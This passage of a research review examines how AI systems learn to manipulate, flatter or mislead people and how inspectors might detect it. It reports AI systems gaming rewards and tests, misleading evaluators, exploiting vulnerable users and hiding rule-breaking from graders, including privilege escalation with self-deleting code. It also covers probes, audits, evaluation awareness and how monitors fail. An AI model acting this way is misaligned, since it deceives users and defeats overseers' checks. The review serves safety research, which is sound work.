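Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also simulated therapy users who were mostly independent-minded, with a gullible minority. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else appropriately. An inspector who measures average effects could easily miss this. If an adviser moved 2% of savers by 40 points and left the rest alone, the average shift would be only 0.8 points.

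The researchers tried two fixes. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into each round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem, and showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gullible users.

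Second, they had another model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which the vetoing model was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed much of the harmful material, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

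Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they call the setting with enjoyable harmful choices unrealistic. They also did not confirm that longer conversations make manipulation worse. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. The therapy and political conversations lasted a single turn, so a model can learn to exploit users without a long-term plan.

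### Learning to convince evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on people's judgements of such arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. Experienced evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

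| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the models' answers, but the models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them.

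When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that the original reward caused the misleading behavior. They also tried a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

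Both studies date from 2024 and used small models. Later work supports the general finding but shows that the size of the effect depends on the details of training. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and it fell in the other model's posts. One model misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose, so the false claims did not always bring a commercial advantage.

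Human preferences do not always favour flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right. For mistaken moral claims, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in a collection of votes by chatbot users, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. The choice of raters and instructions can therefore create an incentive to flatter or remove it.

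Replacing human raters with AI does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Emphasising randomly picked values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

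### Rewarding one step at a time

Training each reply only on its own rating also removes the reward for useful long-term planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the planning. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer looks at each action and estimates how useful it will be later. The agent then learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

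r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. No later reward counts, and the overseer must not base approval on what actually happens next. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. In the language of causal influence diagrams, it has no incentive to control later situations or rewards.

The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

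In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that using nationality improved the score, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and scored about as well as possible without using it.

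The third was a grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's released data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games, while one trained with MONA never did.

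The drawback of MONA is that an agent does not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A pension adviser trained with MONA might never learn an unusual but effective way of explaining risk. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because of this drawback. Imperfect overseers may reduce performance further. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples, the best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer. Heath used very short training runs, so longer ones might close much of the gap.

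MONA helps less when the agent can persuade the overseer. It removes the reward for winning an overseer's trust today in order to get a bad plan approved next month, but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves the reward for making today's action look better than it is. Wen's evaluators judged single answers, and Williams's therapy conversations lasted one turn, so MONA would have left that reward in place in both experiments.

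Having someone other than the saver oversee the pension adviser helps somewhat. If savers approve the adviser's messages themselves, persuading the saver also persuades the overseer. A reviewer who never talks with the adviser is harder to exploit, since the adviser has no information about that person's weaknesses. The adviser could still learn tricks that work on most reviewers. Letting it explain its proposals would help reviewers understand them, but would also give it another opportunity to persuade.

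The company might want to check the reviewers' judgement against results, but that can bring back the original problem. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, this time to influence the copy. Overseers therefore have to judge plans mostly by how good they seem, and a superhuman persuader could be very skilled at making plans seem good. MONA still reduces the problem from long campaigns to single steps, which reviewers can check more easily if they are small.

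### Behaviour that the reward does not explain

Someone who fully understood a model's reward could still miss what the model learned from its training text. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of small models with released versions from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training in which a model imitates example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

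Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 model versions from five families. Before any training as assistants, the models already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor. At that point they rarely abandoned a correct answer just because the user objected, but every model did so more often after further training.

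Yao and colleagues also explain part of the disagreement between earlier studies. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs its confidence in that answer. Later training makes models more confident, so a finished model may change its answer less often while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory. If the reward favours agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, training could change behaviour on both sets without changing the average much. But the findings mean that removing approval from the reward would leave much of the sycophancy in these models.

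Filtering the training text may not be enough either. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

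Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the instructions used in its training, but in 0.9% when given different ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, reports the effect in a small model whose weights were all trained, and between models that did not share a starting point. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the mechanism as still debated, but the effect as strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model.

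Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so they reveal little about how easily a manipulative sales style would spread. But companies often train models on text from other models, and inspectors can't always find a hidden trait by reading that text. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reworded data still passed traits on in many cases, and that a modified training method worked better. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that traits researchers could not produce by directly adjusting a model's internal activity did not spread through unrelated data either, which gives inspectors some help in predicting which traits will spread.

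Rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can also produce others. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that a model did worse on other tests of behaviour after training runs in which it learned to cheat, but not after runs in which it never did. The wider misbehaviour nearly disappeared when the training prompts described such cheating as acceptable. Training the model beforehand on invented documents with the same message changed what it said about cheating but did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

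An inspector of the pension adviser would therefore have to check more than the rewards for talking with savers, because a flaw in the reward for an unrelated task, such as filling in spreadsheets, might also make the adviser less honest with them. The inspector would also need to know which prompts the company used in training and what the model learned, since the same reward can lead to different results.

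Behaviour can change after training too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. A pension company that adds customer profiles to the prompts of a model it has bought could therefore make the model more sycophantic without training it on a new reward.

### How much an inspection is worth

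Despite these gaps, inspecting incentives can reveal problems that other methods miss. Public tests did not detect the model that exploited 2% of users. When a similar model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. But an inspector who knew that gullible users were rating the model and liked encouragement could have predicted the problem without testing the model or exposing anyone to it.

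A reward model is also easier to examine than a persuasive assistant, because it only scores the replies it receives and should score them the same way during an inspection. Inspectors can give it honest and misleading versions of the same advice and compare the scores. However, a superhuman persuader might discover misleading replies that no inspector would think to test. Inspectors can partly solve this by collecting the assistant's highest-scoring replies from training and independently checking their factual claims, though this could still miss subtle appeals to a saver's hopes.

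Finding that training rewards misleading people is therefore a good reason to change the training before release, even if the finished model passes its tests. Finding no such reward is less informative, because the model may still have learned to manipulate from its training text, another model or an unrelated task.

### Making incentives easier to inspect

Researchers need better ways to trace behaviour to particular data and rewards. As a start, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were collections of example replies, not preference data. This does not prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy. Researchers could test that by removing or rewriting the datasets, retraining the model and checking whether the sycophancy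 changes. They could do the same for pressure tactics such as guilt and false urgency.

Controlled comparisons would show how much the choice of reward affects manipulation. Researchers could train copies of one AI pension adviser on sales fees, customers' ratings or experts' scores, keep everything else the same, and test the trained models on real people. They would need several training runs for each reward, because a model may learn to exploit the reward in some runs but not others. Repeating the comparison with models of different persuasive ability would also test the argument that manipulation earns more reward as models become more persuasive.

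Outside auditors can do little of this with only the finished model. Yang and colleagues point out that their study would have been impossible without the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. Auditors would also need the reward models, the prompts used in training, a record of which models generated any artificial data, and the company's reasons for choosing the final version. Companies may refuse to publish such valuable information, but they could let auditors examine it on their premises, or run the auditors' tests and share the results.

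Designs meant to remove incentives to manipulate, such as MONA and path-specific objectives, need to be tested on the most capable models. The original MONA experiments with language models had only two steps and used a small commercial model from 2024. A better test would use long conversations with real people and overseers who have limited time. Researchers could make the agent more persuasive, keep the overseers the same, and compare the overseers' approval of the advice with an independent check of its quality. If approval rose but quality did not, the agent would be learning to persuade its overseers, and the design would have failed for highly persuasive agents, where it is most needed.

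## Reading a model's intent from its reasoning and internals

An inspector who has examined the pension adviser's training may still not know what the finished adviser is trying to do, because it could have picked up an aim from its training text or from a line in its instructions. The inspector can look for that aim by comparing the adviser's behaviour across many situations, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, or measuring its internal activity. Researchers have developed these methods mainly to catch lying, cheating and sabotage, but a skilled persuader may do none of these.

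### Comparing behaviour across situations

One misleading message reveals little about intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would act differently if the opponent had seen the cards. Inspectors can recognise this strategic kind of deception only by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. If it keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

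An inspector could similarly tell the pension adviser that a particular saver responds to bad news by refusing to change anything. An adviser that tells frightening stories to get savers to switch should then stop telling them to this saver, while one that copied the stories from human salespeople may continue. Both harm savers, but if the company forbids the stories, only the first is likely to find another way to get savers to switch.

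Staged tests are hard to interpret because models readily play along with fiction. In one published test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which it snapped to attention and held the President's gaze, which looks more like storytelling than an attempt to deceive. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer. Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning, so its false answers may not have been lies.

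Suspicious replies collected from real products aren't staged, but the model's intent is still ambiguous. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives examples from public models that fit categories such as commercial and emotional manipulation, including a small model's answer to someone who wanted a cheap, sturdy car. Users may well see such answers, but a model can recommend a brand because its training text contained praise for that brand, without aiming to sell anything.

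### Reading the written reasoning

Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer. If the adviser wrote there, "mention the colleagues who switched, because this saver hates being left behind", the inspector would have very strong evidence of intent to manipulate. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that there was no such intent, because models often leave out what influenced them.

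Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to exam questions and measured how often models acknowledged a cue that had influenced their answer. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. R1 still left it out in about two in five cases.

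A model's omissions may also follow a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds for sales advice, an AI adviser might mention an instruction that conflicts with its task but use a helpful customer profile without mentioning it. The paper also distinguishes faithful reasoning from reasoning that outsiders can monitor, since a model can appear faithful and still omit the factor an inspector most needs to know about.

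Inspectors can look for omissions without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. An inspector could ask the pension adviser whether the riskier fund suits a certain saver better, then ask in a separate conversation whether the stable fund does. If it says yes both times, at least one of its explanations omits the real reason for its answer.

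It may also help to ask a model what it meant to do. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unlikely word into a Claude model's answer, and the model typically said, correctly, that it had not intended the word. When they also inserted the concept of that word into the model's earlier internal activity, as if it had been planning to use it, the model said the word was intentional. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on rereading the conversation. However, reporting a planned word is much simpler than reporting a motive, and a model with something to hide may not answer honestly.

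### Probes for deception

A probe can work even if the model never mentions its aim. At each step, a language model's internal activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, h. A simple probe calculates

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are weights learned from labelled examples and σ converts the total into a probability.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2025 probe design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researchers give a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They cut the statement off early ("The blue whale is the...") so that the probe can't just learn to recognise falsehoods. The difference in the model's internal activity then reflects the instruction, and so perhaps an intention to deceive.

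The usual score for such probes is AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading, but it also reacted to some completely honest answers. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

The results were worse on a wider range of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets with a small Google model, and the original probe design averaged 0.689. The best single alternative design averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose after seeing the results. On one set of lies told under pressure, the original design scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Yet probes trained and tested on the same dataset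 scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which shows that the model's activity carried information about deception, but in a different form for each kind.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same problem in a larger model. They trained a probe on 1,000 examples that included plain fabrications and tested it on other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on each kind of lie. These probes read the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether it had just deceived the user.

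| What the model lied about | Probe trained on fabrications (AUC) | Probe trained on the same kind of lie (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it had hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 means that the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its ratings would have been more accurate, but an inspector could not have known that without labelled examples of that kind of lie.

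A perfect score can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history in a very small model. But every lie used the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

Few probes concern persuasion. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes probes that classify whether a persuasion attempt succeeds, which personality traits are present, and whether an argument appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. These probes could help an inspector find the parts of a long conversation worth reading. They do not detect manipulation, since an honest doctor may also appeal to a patient's emotions and succeed.

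### Auditing models with planted behaviour

Researchers can test an entire auditing process by planting a hidden objective or behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In a blind audit by Marks and colleagues in 2025, four human teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that objective, and three of them found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours resemble manipulation: flattering users, agreeing with users who are wrong, steering conversations towards emotional attachment, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

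The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped less. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary conversation.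 The hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, went undetected in about 78% of runs, averaged across tools.

Flattery and emotional bonding were among the easier behaviours to find because the models displayed them in ordinary replies. Selective behaviour was harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. But when the agent had the model write messages as the user, some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An inspector might use the same method to look for an adviser that pressures only bereaved or gullible savers.

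Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One tool showed that a model was thinking about the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong clue that it was faking solutions to tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops naturally. Finding a planted behaviour also doesn't establish that the model intended anything, since the behaviour may be only a habit.

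### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview provides evidence from a frontier model that nobody had deliberately made deceptive. The company released the model to a small group of partners in April 2026. Researchers examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into thousands of *features* that each ideally correspond to one concept, and an activation verbalizer, which describes the activity in words.

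Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how to train such a verbalizer. One copy of the model turns the activity h into a text z, and another tries to reconstruct h from z alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. A description earns a good score only if it preserves information about the original activity. It may still contain false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring words.

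In two cases from early versions of Mythos Preview, the model broke a rule and then covered it up. In the first, it didn't have permission to edit some files, so it found a way to run code with unauthorized privileges and designed the code to delete itself. In a written comment, the model gave an innocent reason, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But its internal features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active, and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

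In the second case, the model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search displayed the answer to its task. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The chain of thought revealed this concealment without the tools for examining the model's internals.

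In a third episode, only the internal evidence pointed to deception. The model used macros after being told not to, then added an unused line to its program stating that it had not used them. Its written text never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer described the line as a signal to possible checkers. Anthropic did not test whether these thoughts about a grader caused the model to add the line. It saw no cover-ups like the first two in the final version.

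These episodes involve computer files, but fooling a grader is a form of influence. They suggest that tools that read a model's internals can detect an attempt to mislead someone even when every visible sentence has an innocent explanation, as might be the case with a superhuman adviser.

### From a feature to an intention

A feature labelled "manipulation" can be active because the adviser is manipulating a saver, warning the saver about a manipulative salesperson, or writing a scene for a novel. Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched training transcripts for unusually strong activity in worrying features. Before people reviewed the results, an automated system removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. In one of the remaining cases, the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched a computer for files about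 how its task would be scored. This behaviour is worth investigating, but the model wasn't manipulating a person.

A feature can also mark rule-breaking without showing whether the model regards it as wrong. When a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, Mythos Preview planned to leave a place for the user to add it later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. In another episode, a feature for guilt was active while the model emptied some files, but it emptied them only because a bug had removed the tool for deleting them. An inspector who took every such signal as a sign of guilty intent would have misjudged both cases.

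Steering gives stronger evidence because it tests causes. Researchers add a multiple α of a feature's direction v to the model's activity h, giving h + αv, and observe what the model does. When they strongly amplified a feature for unsafe code, Mythos Preview searched less for passwords and similar credentials, because it more often treated the search as dangerous and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because searching no longer arose as an option. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour and strong amplification reduced it, so an inspector who tried only one strength could draw the wrong conclusion.

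A feature can reliably cause an action without representing the action's purpose. Amplifying the features for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, apparently because it paused to think less often. That effect is not evidence that it deleted files in order to feel peaceful. Judging whether the pension adviser intends the saver to switch requires testing whether it represents the switch as a result of its message, and whether changing that representation changes the message. This test follows the formal definitions of intent, which tie intent to the outcomes an agent acts to cause.

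A probe for fear or manipulation might also find nothing in an adviser that tracks only which message is most likely to produce a switch. Smith and colleagues make a similar point with a chess program that often plays a recognisable tactic. An opponent can predict the tactic, but the program may find it each time by searching through moves, without ever representing the tactic itself.

A detector that looks for statements the model believes to be false will miss statements that are true but selective. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on omissions detected some lies better than other probes did, but the tests used false answers and denials rather than accurate, one-sided advice. Deception is also hard to detect in human writing. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, collected 2,088 statements, some with lies embedded in mostly true accounts,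 and a language model trained to tell them apart was right only 64% of the time. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a model asked to judge people's intent mostly judged whether their statements were factually plausible. The best evidence against a selective adviser may therefore be that it represents the riskier fund's worst year internally and would mention that year to a saver it was trying to discourage, but omits it when advising this saver.

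### When the model recognises a test

All of this evidence is less useful if the adviser behaves well only because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six public models it examined internally distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), frontier models distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use with accuracy well above chance.

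Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the verbalizer research, reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic found signs of test awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in automated behavioural tests, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real use within the company, the rate was about 0.3%.

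In one of the recognised tests, on commercial manipulation, Mythos Preview was instructed to work sponsored products into its cooking advice without telling the user. The model's replies gave no sign that it suspected a test, but the verbalizer's output described a test of "advertising integrity". Good conduct in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also change its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. When Anthropic suppressed similar representations in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its scores for deception barely changed.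 These experiments give inspectors a partial remedy, which is to repeat a test with the awareness suppressed and compare the results.

Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their measure of this belief by making test prompts more realistic, and it fell as expected. A pension company could go further by replaying real conversations, with customers' permission, up to the point where the adviser has to recommend a fund.

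### Whether stronger models are easier to read

Stronger models may be easier for inspectors to read. A skilled persuader needs accurate concepts of what a saver knows, fears and is likely to do, and these may be easier to locate inside the model than vague ones. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models disclosed more than ordinary ones, and Smith and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that models still struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out the plan. Methods that examine a model's internals have also kept working on large models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that these methods indicated its newer Mythos 5 was aware of breaking rules while it did so.

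The opposing argument is that a stronger model needs to write less because it may do more reasoning within a single step. Future designs may also reason without words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that larger models appear to be better at recognizing tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often thought about being tested or graded and did not always say so. Monitoring can also fail if a model's justifications leave no trace of internal conflict, as in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), or if training rewards the model for looking harmless to its monitors.

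How easily inspectors can detect manipulation depends largely on how far ahead the system has to plan. An adviser that spends a year preparing a saver for a bad investment must track its progress, so inspectors may find the plan in its notes or reasoning. An adviser that rereads the saver's file each week and picks the most effective message needs no such plan, but over a year it could influence the saver just as much. Better methods for detecting plans would catch the first adviser but might miss the second.

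### Making intent easier to test

Detectors need examples whose correct answers researchers already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one way to create them, by training a model to print a section sign whenever it recognises a test but never to say so in words. The sign labels a state that would otherwise be hidden. To study manipulation, researchers could train three models to act as pension advisers and produce similar sales conversations. The first would try to make savers switch, the second would try to inform them, and the third would imitate the first without adjusting to the saver. Smith and colleagues warn that training can produce a habit instead of an aim, so researchers would have to confirm each adviser's aim by changing the situation, for instance by making it counterproductive to frighten savers. Other teams could then test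 their detectors without knowing which adviser was which.

The test conversations should include accurate but one-sided advice, flattery, pressure and slow changes over many sessions. They should also include harmless examples that use the same concepts, such as a warning about a scam, a manipulative character in a story, or an honest account of a frightening market crash. If a probe can't separate these from manipulation, it is detecting the topic rather than the manipulation. Researchers should also leave whole kinds of manipulation out of the training examples and test the probe on them, because the results on lying suggest that probes may fail on kinds that weren't in their training examples.

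When a detector finds a possible aim, researchers could test whether it affects the adviser's choices. They could edit the adviser's internal prediction that a frightening message will cause a switch, then see whether it chooses a plainer message. They would need to try several strengths of edit, compare the results with random edits, and check that the adviser still answered normally. Current tools are rough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried editing a model's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the edit worked only about half the time. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the aim is absent.

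Regulators also need error rates, which an AUC score doesn't provide. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is manipulative and a detector catches 90% of those. Out of a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900. The usefulness of its alarms would depend on how often it also flags honest conversations.

| Honest conversations flagged | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are correct (invented example) |
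|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90% |

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate could help reviewers decide which conversations to read, but a regulator could not fairly punish a company based on its alarms. Moustafa and colleagues left acceptable false alarm rates to future work. Developers should measure these rates on models from other companies and on models newer than those used to build the detector. Researchers could repeat the measurements on increasingly persuasive models to find out whether intent becomes easier or harder to read.

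## What deployed systems and real incidents show

Researchers design laboratory tests to find problems they already have in mind. Deployed systems have also gone wrong in ways their makers were not checking for, and these cases give some idea of which target would have revealed the problem and how early.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them noticeably more than the old one. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people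 were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model handled memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that retrained the model without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. However, Williams and colleagues had already produced similar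 behaviour by training on simulated users' ratings.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The behaviour tests that OpenAI did run generally had good results. In a trial comparing the update with the old version, the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

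The comparison between users was a well-designed test of effects, but it mainly recorded whether people liked the replies and how they used the product. OpenAI might have caught the problem at this stage if it had also checked whether users formed false beliefs or riskier plans. A small trial could still have missed serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

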